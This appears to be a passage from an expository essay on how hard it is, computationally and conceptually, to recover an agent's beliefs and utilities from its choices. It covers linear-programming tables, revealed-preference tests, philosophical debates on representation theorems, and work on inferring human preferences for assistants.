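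When the quantities are not interchangeable, some dependence between them is possible. Camara gives the example of a consumer who chooses where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. The consumer can plan the purchases separately for each location and then pick the location. In general, utility must satisfy a condition called Hadwiger separability, which limits how often decisions interact. This result needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, roughly that solving 3SAT takes exponential time even with advice that depends only on the input's length.

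The hidden-string agent does not contradict these theorems. Liu observes that the difficulty in Camara's model comes from the enormous number of options on a menu, while the hidden-string agent compares only two acts at a time. Camara's agents also know the chances, so an observer has no probabilities to recover.

Camara argues that agents can have good reason not to choose in this way. For many objectives, fast approximation algorithms guarantee a fixed share of the best possible payoff, such as half or two thirds, but no continuous utility function explains their choices. If NP-complete problems have no fast algorithms even with free advice, fast agents that do maximise the expected value of some utility function cannot guarantee any fixed share of the payoff they care about. An agent that pursues such an objective sensibly would therefore break the promise of consistency, and an observer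 who relied on that promise would be looking for functions that do not exist.

Lopez-Wild's computable version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem keeps their axioms and adds computability conditions. The set of outcomes may be infinite, like the real numbers, as long as a computer can approximate any outcome by a point from a countable list and can compute distances between points on the list. The preferences must also be computable, meaning that for any gamble with finitely many listed outcomes and fractions as probabilities, one algorithm lists everything the agent strictly prefers to it and another lists everything the agent likes strictly less. The theorem then gives an algorithm that computes the utility of any outcome to any desired precision. The converse, that a computable utility function gives computable preferences in this sense, has been proved only for outcome sets that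 are compact in a computable sense, such as a closed interval of numbers.

The assumption about lists covers strict preferences but not ties. For example, a gamble might win with probability ½ + 2⁻ᵗ if a given computer program halts after *t* steps, and with probability ½ if it never halts. Running the program for long enough gives this probability to any desired precision. But deciding whether the gamble is better than a fair coin toss for the same prize, or tied with it, means deciding whether the program ever halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

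MacIver (2022), in *Three key problems with Von-Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theory*, argues that a reasonable agent would not care about such small differences and would choose more or less at random between options very close in value. MacIver takes this as evidence that the theory misdescribes reasonable agents, because it requires a definite ranking even when ranking the options is not worth the effort.

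An algorithm that tries all 2ⁿ strings will eventually find the one the hidden-string agent is certain of, so computability is not the obstacle.

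## What stays easy: predicting choices and other special cases

Beliefs and utilities are hard to recover from a list of choices because the comparisons involve unknown probabilities multiplied by unknown utilities. An observer who doesn't need to separate the two can fit the same list with linear programming and use the result to predict new choices.

### One number for each state and outcome

The method replaces each product *P*(*s*) · *u*(*o*) with a single unknown, *w*(*s*, *o*), which is what outcome *o* adds to an act's value if the act gives it in state *s*. These numbers form a state-dependent utility table, with one row for each state and one column for each outcome. If the agent likes *f* at least as much as *g*, then

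Σₛ *w*(*s*, *f*(*s*)) ≥ Σₛ *w*(*s*, *g*(*s*)),

which is linear in the unknowns. For a strict preference, the observer can require the left side to exceed the right by at least 1, because multiplying the whole table by a positive number preserves every comparison. Linear programming then finds a table that fits the list, or shows that there isn't one, in polynomial time. Adding the same number to every cell in a row raises the value of every act equally, so the observer can also set the column for the worst outcome to 0.

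Multiplying a probability function by a utility function always gives a table, but some tables don't factor, meaning that no single pair of such functions produces all their cells. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) gives an example, taken from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, with two states and three outcomes. Here the states are the two possible winners of a horse race, A and B, and the outcomes are a car, a motorcycle and no prize. Ann gives A a probability of 0.1 and the motorcycle a utility of 0.1. Ben gives A a probability of 0.3 and the motorcycle a utility of 0.4. Both give the car a utility of 1 and no prize a utility of 0.

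| Cell of the table | Ann | Ben | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car if A wins | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.200 |
| Motorcycle if A wins | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.065 |
| Car if B wins | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.800 |
| Motorcycle if B wins | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.185 |

In the average table, the motorcycle is worth 32.5% of a car if A wins (0.065/0.2) and about 23% if B wins (0.185/0.8). A utility function gives the motorcycle one value whichever horse wins, so the average table doesn't factor. It still ranks all nine possible acts as Ben does. For instance, both tables rank a guaranteed motorcycle above a bet on A for the car, by 0.40 to 0.30 in Ben's table and by 0.25 to 0.20 in the average. An observer who knew Ben's complete ranking and ran a linear program could therefore get the average table, which contains neither his belief nor his utility for the motorcycle.

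As Nau explains, the tables that fit a finite list form a convex set, so the average of any two of them also fits. Averaging two tables that factor can give one that doesn't, and the factoring tables that fit a list may even lie in separate pieces. The construction of lists from 3SAT formulas uses this separation by giving each setting that makes the formula true its own piece.

### What the factoring requirement adds

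Suppose someone prefers an umbrella to an ice cream if it rains, and the ice cream if it stays dry. These preferences fit a table that gives the umbrella a high number in the rain and the ice cream a high number in the dry. They fit no representation by beliefs and utilities, because the umbrella would need both a higher and a lower utility than the ice cream. If linear programming finds no table that fits, the preferences are inconsistent, but finding one does not show that they are consistent.

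This test is useless for lists that come from 3SAT formulas, because a table fits every one of them, even when no setting makes the formula true. Let *q* = 1/(1.5*n* + 5). In the table, outcome 1 contributes 1.5*q* in each state *e*ᵢ, halfway between the values for false and true, and *q* in each calibrating state. Outcome *b* contributes *q* in *t*₃ and nothing in any other state. Outcome *a*ᵢ contributes 0.75*q* in *e*ᵢ, 0.25*q* in each of *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, and nothing in any other state.

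The two acts that previously forced each variable to be true or false are now both worth 0.75*q*, and the halfway values satisfy every clause entry. The same table works for any set of clauses. It does not factor, because *b* is worth as much as outcome 1 in *t*₃ and nothing in *t*₁. These lists are therefore hard because each outcome must have the same utility in every state.

That requirement also makes predictions more precise. In another of Nau's examples, retold with horses, an act *X* gives nothing if A wins, a motorcycle if B wins and a car if C wins. The observer knows that each horse has at least a 10% chance and that the agent likes *X* at least as much as a 50% chance of the car. Two further preferences imply that the expected utility of *X* exceeds 0.5 by at least *P*(A) · (0.9 − *u*) and by at least *P*(B) · (*u* − 0.1), where *u* is the utility of the motorcycle.

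*u* can't be both at least 0.9 and at most 0.1, so at least one of these amounts is positive. Nau calculates that *X* must be worth at least 0.564. A table that doesn't factor can make the motorcycle worth 90% of a car if A wins and 10% if B wins, which reduces both amounts to zero and lets *X* be worth exactly 0.5. An observer who knows that the table must factor can therefore predict that the agent would choose *X* over a 55% chance of the car, while one who considers every table that fits can't predict the choice.

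Nau found the lower limit of 0.564 by nonlinear programming. He also proposes a stronger axiom of state-independence that adds linear constraints in rounds. The first round raises the lower limit from 0.5 to 0.54 and later rounds approach 0.564, but he considers this a cumbersome way to compute the limit. For arbitrary lists, computing such limits exactly is at least as hard as testing consistency, because the limits exist only if some representation fits the list.

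### Predicting choices from a random sample

A table can predict well even if its cells are wrong. Suppose the comparisons an agent faces are drawn at random from a fixed source, and the observer has seen *N* of them. Many tables may fit, so the observer picks the one with the smallest sum of squared cells. Finding it is a convex quadratic problem, which can also be solved in polynomial time. With *n* states and *m* outcomes, the table has *d* = *n*(*m* − 1) unknown cells, because the column for the worst outcome is 0.

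At most *d* of the comparisons are needed to fix this table, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. To see how well it predicts, take *N* + 1 random comparisons, hide one of them at random and fit a table to the rest. If the hidden comparison is not among the *d* that matter, the table is the same as if the observer had used all *N* + 1, so it gets the hidden comparison right. The chance of a wrong prediction, averaged over random samples, is therefore at most

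*d*/(*N* + 1).

In the earlier race with four horses and five prizes, *d* is 4 × 4 = 16, and there are 195,000 pairs of different acts. After seeing which act the agent chooses in 1,599 randomly drawn pairs, the observer mispredicts at most 1% of new choices on average. The guarantee holds only if the new choices come from the same source, so it doesn't cover predictions about unusual bets by an observer who has seen only small everyday ones.

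In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) study how much data a theory of choice needs. They imagine a theorist who designs a questionnaire to support a theory, and a journal editor who suspects that no set of answers could have refuted it. The theory's VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, is the number of questions in the longest questionnaire with this defect. The higher it is, the more data an observer needs to predict choices well.

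Basu and Echenique assume that the agent values money in proportion to its amount, so only the beliefs are unknown. The VC dimension of expected utility then grows in proportion to the number of states, and with ten states, 11 comparisons are enough to satisfy the editor. Choquet expected utility, in which the agent's degrees of belief need not add up the way probabilities do, takes more than 250 comparisons for ten states and more than 180,000 for 20. In the maxmin theory, the agent judges each act by the least favourable of several probability functions, and no number of comparisons is enough when there are three or more states.

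Basu and Echenique note that unknown utilities would raise all these figures. For expected utility with finitely many outcomes, the increase is limited because every representation gives a table. Tables can produce every possible pattern of answers on at most *d* comparisons, so the VC dimension of expected utility is also at most *d*. The difficulty of extraction therefore does not come from a shortage of data.

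Prediction becomes hard again if the observer insists on using one probability function and one utility function. No fast extractor can reproduce 99.6% of the comparisons in the list with repeated entries unless RP = NP. If the random source draws from that list, a fast learner that always had at least an even chance of finding two functions with 99.6% accuracy would be such an extractor. Finding accurate functions from random samples is therefore also hard unless RP = NP. A table reaches the same average accuracy after about 250 observed choices per cell.

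Using a table saves computation but takes more data, because a table has many more unknowns. The list for a formula with 100 variables covers 105 states and 103 outcomes, which takes 205 free numbers to describe as beliefs and utilities and 10,710 as a table. A learner with unlimited computing power could search for the belief and utility functions directly, and would need data roughly in proportion to *n* + *m* instead of *n* times *m*.

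Pitt and Valiant found the same contrast in 1988, in a theorem about learning logical formulas from examples. A 3-term DNF formula consists of three groups joined by "or", with the literals in each group joined by "and", such as:

(*a* and *b*) or (*c* and *d*) or (*e* and *f*)

The learner sees random settings of the variables and whether each one makes the formula true. Pitt and Valiant proved that no fast learner can always find an accurate formula of this form unless RP = NP. Their proof starts from the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that linked points have different colours.

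A learner can still predict the answers easily by using a different kind of formula. Multiplying out the example gives eight clauses joined by "and", each with one literal from each group, such as "*a* or *c* or *e*". With *n* variables, at most 8*n*³ such clauses are possible. The learner starts with all of them and deletes every clause that is false in an example where the hidden formula is true. Given enough examples, the remaining clauses predict well, but they may not correspond to any formula with three groups, just as a table that predicts well may not factor.

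### Few states or few outcomes

Once the observer fixes either the probabilities or the utilities, recovering the other is a linear problem. With few states, the observer can therefore try many possible beliefs and solve a linear program for the utilities each time.

Suppose the observer tries every belief in which each probability is a whole number of hundredths. Two states give 101 such beliefs and four states give 176,851, but ten states give about 4 trillion. With four states and utilities between 0 and 1, rounding the true probabilities to hundredths changes the difference in expected utility between any two acts by less than 0.04. If the preferences are consistent, the linear program for at least one of these beliefs has a solution when the observer allows errors of that size. Making the grid of probabilities finer reduces the error, and the work grows only polynomially if the number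 of states is fixed.

The same approach works with few outcomes. If there are three, and the observer knows which is best and which is worst, only the utility of the third is unknown. The observer can try 1,001 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, solving a linear program for the probabilities each time, however many states there are. One value will be within 0.0005 of the truth, so the error in any comparison is at most 0.0005. The hardness proof for approximate extraction allows errors of up to a small multiple of 1/*n*², which a grid can match in polynomial time if the number of states or the number of outcomes is fixed. Lists that are hard at that precision must therefore have many states and many outcomes, unless RP = NP.

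Economists rely on these special cases. Polisson and colleagues report that their test for unknown beliefs becomes much simpler with two states, a common number in laboratory experiments and theoretical work. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, apply a later version of the test to an experiment with three states. The 154 subjects each made 50 choices about how to divide money among three securities, each paying out in one state. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of 1/3 and that the other two shared the remaining 2/3, so a single number describes a subject's entire belief. For each value of that number, the test is a set of linear inequalities.

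The experiment gave subjects no reason to think either uncertain state more likely than the other, so Dembo and colleagues mostly assume that all three states have probability 1/3. They report that assuming other beliefs made little difference. No subject's choices fit expected utility exactly, but the choices of about 29% fit if the observer allows for a subject wasting less than a tenth of each budget.

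Dembo and colleagues use the same criterion to choose which rival theories to test. In one theory, the agent gives extra weight to the worse of the two uncertain payoffs, and a single number sets how much. Fixing that number makes the test linear, so they repeat it for a range of values. In a second theory, the agent considers many possible beliefs and combines the expected utilities under each through a curved function. The inequalities stay nonlinear even when the observer fixes the curve and the weights on the beliefs, so they leave this theory untested.

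### Purchases at known prices

Recovering preferences from ordinary shopping is easy, because the observer needs only one utility function over bundles of goods. Suppose a shopper buys 2 loaves and 4 bottles when a loaf costs $1 and a bottle costs $2, then buys 4 loaves and 2 bottles when the prices are reversed. Both purchases cost $10, and each time the other bundle would have cost $8. The shopper has revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other, which no utility function can explain if more is always better.

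The general rule, called GARP, forbids such cycles of any length. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases obey the rule exactly when some utility function explains them, and Hal Varian gave a polynomial-time test in 1982. The test records which bundles the shopper could have afforded at each set of prices, then checks for forbidden cycles. For 50 purchases, this takes on the order of 125,000 elementary steps.

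Afriat's theorem also provides the utility function. Write *x*ᵏ for the bundle the shopper bought on occasion *k*, and *p*ᵏ for the prices. As Echenique explains in his survey, it is enough to find a number *V*ᵏ and a positive number λᵏ for each occasion such that, for every pair of occasions *j* and *k*,

*V*ᵏ ≤ *V*ʲ + λʲ *p*ʲ · (*x*ᵏ − *x*ʲ).

Here *V*ᵏ is the utility of bundle *x*ᵏ and λᵏ is the value of an extra dollar. The prices and bundles are known, so the inequalities are linear in *V*ᵏ and λᵏ. The utility of any other bundle *x* is then the smallest value of *V*ʲ + λʲ *p*ʲ · (*x* − *x*ʲ) over all *j*.

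If the shopper can buy any fraction of a unit, finding the best affordable bundle under this utility function is a linear program. This is a simple case of the result cited earlier from Camara: if any preferences can explain a set of purchases, some tractable preferences can too. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman, in *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* (2011), conclude from it that limits on computation have no observable consequences for consumer theory.

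When the data are purchases of securities, the probabilities *P* and utilities *u* are both unknown again, but Echenique and Saito showed that logarithms make the problem linear for a risk-averse investor. In a table of values *w*(*s*, *o*), the comparisons between acts are linear, but the requirement that *w* factor into *P* and *u* is not. Taking logarithms makes the factoring requirement linear, because log *w*(*s*, *o*) = log *P*(*s*) + log *u*(*o*) whenever *P*(*s*) and *u*(*o*) are positive, but it makes the comparisons nonlinear because they contain sums. An investor's purchases give conditions without sums, so these conditions and the factoring requirement are both linear in the logarithms.

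In this setting, separating belief from value makes the theory stricter but keeps the test tractable. Suppose an investor can buy two securities, each paying $1 in a different one of two possible states. At prices of $2 and $1, the investor buys 3 units of the first and 2 of the second. At prices of $1 and $2, the investor buys 4 of the first and 5 of the second. Both times, the investor holds more of the security that costs twice as much. A risk-averse investor with one utility function for money does this only if the state in which that security pays is at least twice as likely as the other. The two purchases therefore require each state to be at least twice as likely as the other, which is impossible.

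State-dependent utility can explain both purchases. For example, the first three dollars in the first state might be worth 4 each and any further dollars 1 each, while every dollar in the second state is worth 2. Echenique and Saito give one axiom for expected utility and a weaker one for state-dependent utility. The conditions behind both axioms are linear in logarithms.

Each axiom puts a condition on the prices in balanced chains of purchases. For expected utility, a chain is balanced if each occasion and each state appears equally often on both sides of its comparisons. Such chains can be arbitrarily long, so no algorithm can check them all one by one. Echenique and Saito instead count how often a chain uses each comparison and write the balance requirements as linear equations in these counts. Because repeating a chain does not affect whether it violates the axiom, the counts can be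 fractions, and linear programming can search for a violation. The method assumes a single good, money, in each state, and Echenique and Saito say it does not easily extend to several goods.

### Unknown ideals, several rankings and mistakes

An observer may need to try far fewer cases than it first appears. *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (He and Hu, 2026) studies a kind of survey that Seror introduced to elicit political preferences. A respondent answers the same *m* questions in *n* rounds, and each round permits only some combinations of answers. The respondent has an ideal set of answers, called the peak, unlike a shopper, who always wants more. The observer does not know the peak.

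In each round, the peak may lie on either side of the permitted answers, so *n* rounds give 2ⁿ possible patterns. Once the observer fixes a pattern, the test is the same as for ordinary shopping. He and Hu prove that, with *m* questions, at most 2(*m* + 1)*n* patterns need checking. With one question, for example, the *n* answers divide the scale into at most *n* + 1 gaps, and every peak within a gap gives the same pattern. With 10 questions and 20 rounds, the limit is 440 patterns instead of 1,048,576. Their algorithm finds a peak and a utility function in polynomial time whenever the answers fit the theory.

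For 3SAT lists, by contrast, no one has found such a shortcut through the 2ⁿ settings of the variables.

Explaining choices from menus can also be easy or hard, depending on what the observer is looking for. A single ranking that explains the choices is easy to find. *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, by Apesteguia and Ballester, gives a method for a person whose choices from every possible menu obey the weak axiom of revealed preference. The axiom says that if the person chooses *x* when *y* is available, they choose *y* from another menu containing both only if they also choose *x*. The method ranks the items chosen from the full menu highest, removes them, ranks the items chosen from the remaining menu next, and so on.

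When the record covers only some menus, the weak axiom does not in general guarantee a ranking, although Apesteguia and Ballester say it does. A person who chooses *a* from {*a*, *b*}, *b* from {*b*, *c*} and *c* from {*a*, *c*} obeys the axiom, yet no ranking explains the three choices. With an incomplete record, an observer must also rule out longer cycles, which is still fast.

If no single ranking fits, the observer can look for the smallest set of rankings such that each choice is best according to at least one of them. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this problem is NP-complete when the record covers an arbitrary collection of menus. The problem is probably easier when the record covers every menu and the person picks exactly one item from each, because running time is measured against the length of the record, and ten items give 1,023 menus. A simple search through possible sets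 of rankings takes much less than exponential time in the length of such a record. Smeulders, Crama and Spieksma (2019), in *Revealed preference theory*, survey the complexity of many related problems, including group choices and partly random choices.

Testing whether all of a respondent's answers fit the peak theory is easy, but mistakes in the record can make the problem hard. If the answers don't all fit, a natural measure of how well they fit is the largest share of rounds that are jointly consistent with the theory. He and Hu prove that computing this share is NP-hard.

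State-dependent tables have the same weakness, even without uncertainty. Suppose there is only one state and the list contains strict preferences between outcomes, some of which form cycles. Finding the largest consistent part means removing as few preferences as possible to break every cycle, which is one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. If the agent sometimes errs, an observer can instead look for the table that minimises the total size of the violations. This is again a linear program, but the resulting table may contradict more of the agent's choices than necessary.

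## What this means for inferring beliefs and values from behaviour

An observer who tries to infer an agent's beliefs and values from its choices can face three obstacles. The choices may be inconsistent, so that no pair of probability and utility functions fits them. They may be ambiguous, so that several very different pairs fit. Or a pair may fit, but nobody can find it in a reasonable time.

### No fit, several fits, or one that is hard to find

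Inconsistent choices are common in experiments. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, cites a 1998 study by Birnbaum and Navarrete that offered these two lotteries:

| Lottery | Chance of $12 | Chance of $14 | Chance of $90 | Chance of $96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 0% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 0% | 5% | 85% |

Most subjects chose B. But the expected utility of A is higher by

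0.05 × (*u*($14) − *u*($12) + *u*($96) − *u*($90)),

which is positive for anyone who prefers more money to less. No representation fits people who want more money, accept the stated chances and still strictly prefer B.

Different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choice. Suppose someone pays $15 for a smoke alarm that would prevent all fire damage for a year. They may think a fire has a 1 in 100 chance and would be as bad as losing $2,000, or that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would be as bad as losing $20,000. The expected loss is $20 either way, so the purchase alone can't show which combination they hold.

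An agent's beliefs and utilities can be hard to find even when its choices are consistent and have only one representation. A list of choices built from a 3SAT formula with exactly one solution has exactly one representation when utilities are scaled so that outcomes 0 and 1 have utilities 0 and 1. Unless RP = NP, no fast method finds that representation for every such list.

The RP/NP result concerns only this last obstacle. A faster algorithm would not make inconsistent choices consistent, and if several pairs of functions fit the choices, it would return one without showing that it was the right one.

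If a search returns beliefs and utilities, the observer can quickly check them against every recorded choice. If it returns nothing, the observer may not know whether the choices are inconsistent or the search was not good enough. No fast test can always tell these cases apart unless RP = NP, because deciding whether any beliefs and utilities fit a list of choices is NP-hard.

### Being representable and having beliefs

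Some ambiguity remains even under Savage's theorem, which gives an agent with rich enough preferences exactly one probability function. This function is unique only among those that reproduce the preferences through the expected utility formula. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that without this formula, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. So even if a probability function can represent an agent's preferences, the agent's actual degrees of belief may be different.

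Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, replace every probability *p* below 1 with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, and certainty with infinity. For the cook who thinks the sixth egg has a 90% chance of being good, "good" then gets the number 8 and "rotten" gets about −0.89. The new numbers rank events in the same order, so a cook who bets on whichever event has the higher number makes the same bets as before. The cook's choices among all other acts also stay the same if the cook converts each number *b* back to the probability 1 − 1/(*b* + 2) before multiplying by the utilities.

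In another of their examples, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves Holmes's preferences unchanged. Holmes is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Since his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

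A behaviourist, in Lopez-Wild's sense, would reply that this cannot happen. Neth calls this view constructivism and attributes it to Savage, at least for judgements about which of two events is more likely. On the opposing view, which Lopez-Wild calls mentalism and Neth calls realism, preferences can still help measure beliefs.

Meacham and Weisberg respond that constructivism is either a claim about real minds or a definition. As a claim about real minds, it conflicts with the evidence. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Many would also rather leave a room than brush a cockroach off their desk, although they know cockroaches are harmless. An observer who ignored disgust might conclude from this choice that they think cockroaches are dangerous.

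Treated as a definition, constructivism avoids this evidence but applies to hardly anyone, since most people's preferences break the axioms. It also makes the advice to maximise expected utility pointless, because anyone who has beliefs and utilities in the defined sense already follows it. The first objection is weaker when the observer knows that an agent is consistent, as extraction assumes. But Holmes's preferences are consistent, so his case still counts against reading an agent's mind directly from the functions.

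The philosopher David Christensen tries to connect preferences and beliefs with the norm that an agent ought to prefer a bet on whichever of two events it is more confident in. He argues that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms can follow this norm only if its degrees of belief are probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg reply that an agent whose degrees of belief are the transformed numbers, such as 8 and −0.89, follows the norm equally well.

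Zynda accepts that many numerical functions fit the same preferences and treats only what they all have in common as real. On this view, the cook really does find "good" more likely than "rotten", but the figure of 90% depends on the choice of scale. Meacham and Weisberg object that the cook could then no longer think one event *much* more likely than another, or be more confident of something than another cook is. They argue that such differences affect how people decide. For example, someone choosing between bets on two events that seem almost equally likely may deliberate for longer or decide out of habit.

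In *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, Elliott defends a richer notion of belief, starting with separate rankings of acts by preference and events by confidence. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an act worth one unit of utility if *E* happens and an act worth three units if *E* does not happen, where each act is otherwise worth nothing. If the agent maximises expected utility, it must be three times as confident that *E* will happen as that it won't, so it gives *E* a probability of 75%. Elliott proves that, under eight conditions, exactly one probability function fits the preferences, and that this function also matches the confidence ranking. Elliott concludes that ratios of confidence can be meaningful, partly because of how confidence interacts with preference.

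Some of the eight conditions are very restrictive. For example, the outcomes must be equally spaced in utility, and some event must have a probability of one half. Elliott doesn't claim that people satisfy them, only that an expected-utility maximiser could. The argument also assumes realism and the expected utility formula, so someone who doubts that the agent uses this formula can reject it. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses more generally when two representations are different ways of saying the same thing, and proposes a "structural" realism in place of Zynda's weaker kind.

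Adopting Zynda's more modest notion of belief, which ranks states by likelihood without giving them numerical probabilities, would not make extraction easier. In a list built from a 3SAT formula, state *e*ᵢ is twice as likely as *t*₁ if variable *v*ᵢ is true, and exactly as likely if it is false. A correct ranking therefore gives a setting of the variables that makes the formula true.

### Separating values from planning errors

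So far, the observer has assumed that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. If the agent may also make systematic mistakes, its behaviour fits many more explanations. For example, the cook who prefers to break the egg into a saucer would make the same choices as a second cook who has the opposite utilities and always picks the act with the *lowest* expected utility. Their choices match because changing the sign of every utility also changes the sign of every expected utility.

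Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner includes all the person's biases, limits and false beliefs. It turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if the planner turns that reward function into the policy the person follows.

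"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) first proves that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof chooses a planner, which maps reward functions to policies, that produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is. Without assumptions about the planner, we therefore can't infer anything about an agent's values from its behaviour.

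This is also a problem for an assistant meant to act on the person's behalf. A policy's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have.

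A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. They give three very simple explanations that fit any behaviour:

- The person values nothing, and the planner just produces the observed policy.
- The person values doing exactly what they do in each situation, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
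- The person disvalues exactly what they do in each situation, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These explanations are simple because a short program can build each of them from any other compatible explanation. The program applies the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy, and then adds one of the three interpretations. Doing this adds only a small fixed length, provided the programming language can express the basic steps briefly. Each of the three explanations is almost as short as the shortest explanation possible, so the true explanation can't be much shorter.

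We also can't distinguish a person's values from their opposites by choosing the simplest explanation. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, then the same reward function with its sign reversed fits equally well when paired with a planner that reverses the sign back before running the original planner. This second pair needs only a slightly longer program.

Mindermann and Armstrong further conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the simplest ones. They argue that such an explanation must include precise details about human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation has to specify the size of this effect and of many others. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary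 between cultures and individuals, and within one person over time. The conjecture is unproven because "reasonable" has no formal definition, but the result about opposite values does not depend on the conjecture.

A fast extraction algorithm would not solve this problem. Mindermann and Armstrong's observer knows the person's whole policy and has unlimited computing power, but still cannot choose between the explanations. If RP equalled NP, an observer could quickly find functions that reproduce a list of choices, but reading them as the agent's beliefs and values would still require assuming that the agent tries to maximise expected utility and succeeds.

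People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude from this that people must share assumptions, beyond simplicity, that were not learned from observing behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for the smallest set that would let an observer infer the rest.

### Learning preferences when beliefs are unknown

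Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that people choose optimally apart from random errors. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, instead allow for false beliefs and temptation, and infer both along with the person's utilities.

Their agent chooses an action *a* with probability proportional to exp(α · EU(*a*)), where EU is the expected utility the agent assigns to the action. If α is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, it chooses the best action more reliably. The agent may also discount rewards *d* steps away by the factor 1/(1 + *kd*), which economists call hyperbolic discounting. With *k* = 1 and *d* in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2 and $110 in 31 days about 3.4, so the agent plans to wait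 for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

Not all agents foresee these changes of mind. In the main example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. She is "naive", because she did not expect to give in. Beth has similar preferences but is "sophisticated", so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the doughnuts.

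The observer sees only Alice's route. It assigns a prior probability to each possible combination of utilities, beliefs, discounting, foresight and randomness, then updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. If Alice is naive, her route implies that she values the café more than the doughnut shop, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

Unknown beliefs add another explanation for Beth's route. Suppose the noodle shop is closed and the observer doesn't know whether Beth knew. She may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have walked towards the noodle shop expecting it to be open. The second explanation requires that she strongly believed the shop was open and had a high utility for noodles. If she thought it was closed, her route gives no information about how much she likes noodles. The observer assigns a probability to each explanation.

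Evans and colleagues compared the model with people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 subjects knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had seen it go to the café twice before. They rated several explanations of a route like Alice's or Beth's, and rated giving in to temptation and avoiding temptation highest. In the second, subjects had none of this background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. For both routes, the model's three most likely kinds of explanation matched the subjects'.

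In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the subjects agreed. A model without temptation gave doughnuts as the agent's preference. The 54% is weak evidence. Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but if each subject gave one answer, the margin is about 14 points and the result is compatible with an even split.

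All these inferences depend on what the observer fixes in advance. Evans and colleagues fix the map, the formula for choosing, the two kinds of error and the range of values each unknown can take. They treat every value within those ranges as equally likely at the start. The 59% depends on this prior, and rises if the observer considers very random behaviour less likely from the start. In Mindermann and Armstrong's terms, these are normative assumptions. They exclude a planner that deliberately chooses the worst option. Testing the model against human judgement can show that people make similar assumptions, but not that the inferred preferences are correct.

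The calculations were feasible because the towns were small. The program tried every combination of values on a grid. With ten values for each unknown, six unknowns give a million combinations and 20 unknowns give 10²⁰.

Using Bayes' rule does not avoid the hardness result. Suppose an observer reads a consistent list built from a 3SAT formula with *n* variables, and the agent never makes a mistake. Suppose also that the observer's prior gives equal weight to every pair of probability and utility functions whose values are fractions from 0 to 1 with denominators of at most 2*n* + 5. The posterior then puts all its probability on representations of the list. Any sample from it gives a setting of the variables that makes the formula true, so a fast sampler would be a fast extractor.

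Andrews's 2026 proposal for scoring language models' choices holds different things fixed. It uses Echenique and Saito's test, in which every outcome is an amount of money, the observer knows all the prices, and the buyer is risk-averse. The test needs no prior. But passing it shows only that *some* beliefs and utilities fit a language model's choices. As with Holmes, we would need further evidence that they describe anything inside the model.

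### Typical cases and further questions

The hardness result concerns the worst case. Real choices may be much easier to decode than lists built from logical formulas, especially if the choices involve few states or few outcomes. An observer can therefore reasonably try a method that has no guarantee, because any functions it returns are easy to check.

If the method finds no beliefs and utilities that fit the list of preferences, the observer should not conclude that the agent is irrational, because the list may be consistent but hard to solve. Hard cases are more likely if someone has a reason to create them, for example by programming an agent to be certain of one prime factor of a very large number.

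Asking questions also avoids the hardness result in many cases, including the race with four horses and the lists built from 3SAT formulas. This is a good reason to run an experiment instead of analysing old records, if the agent is available and willing to answer.

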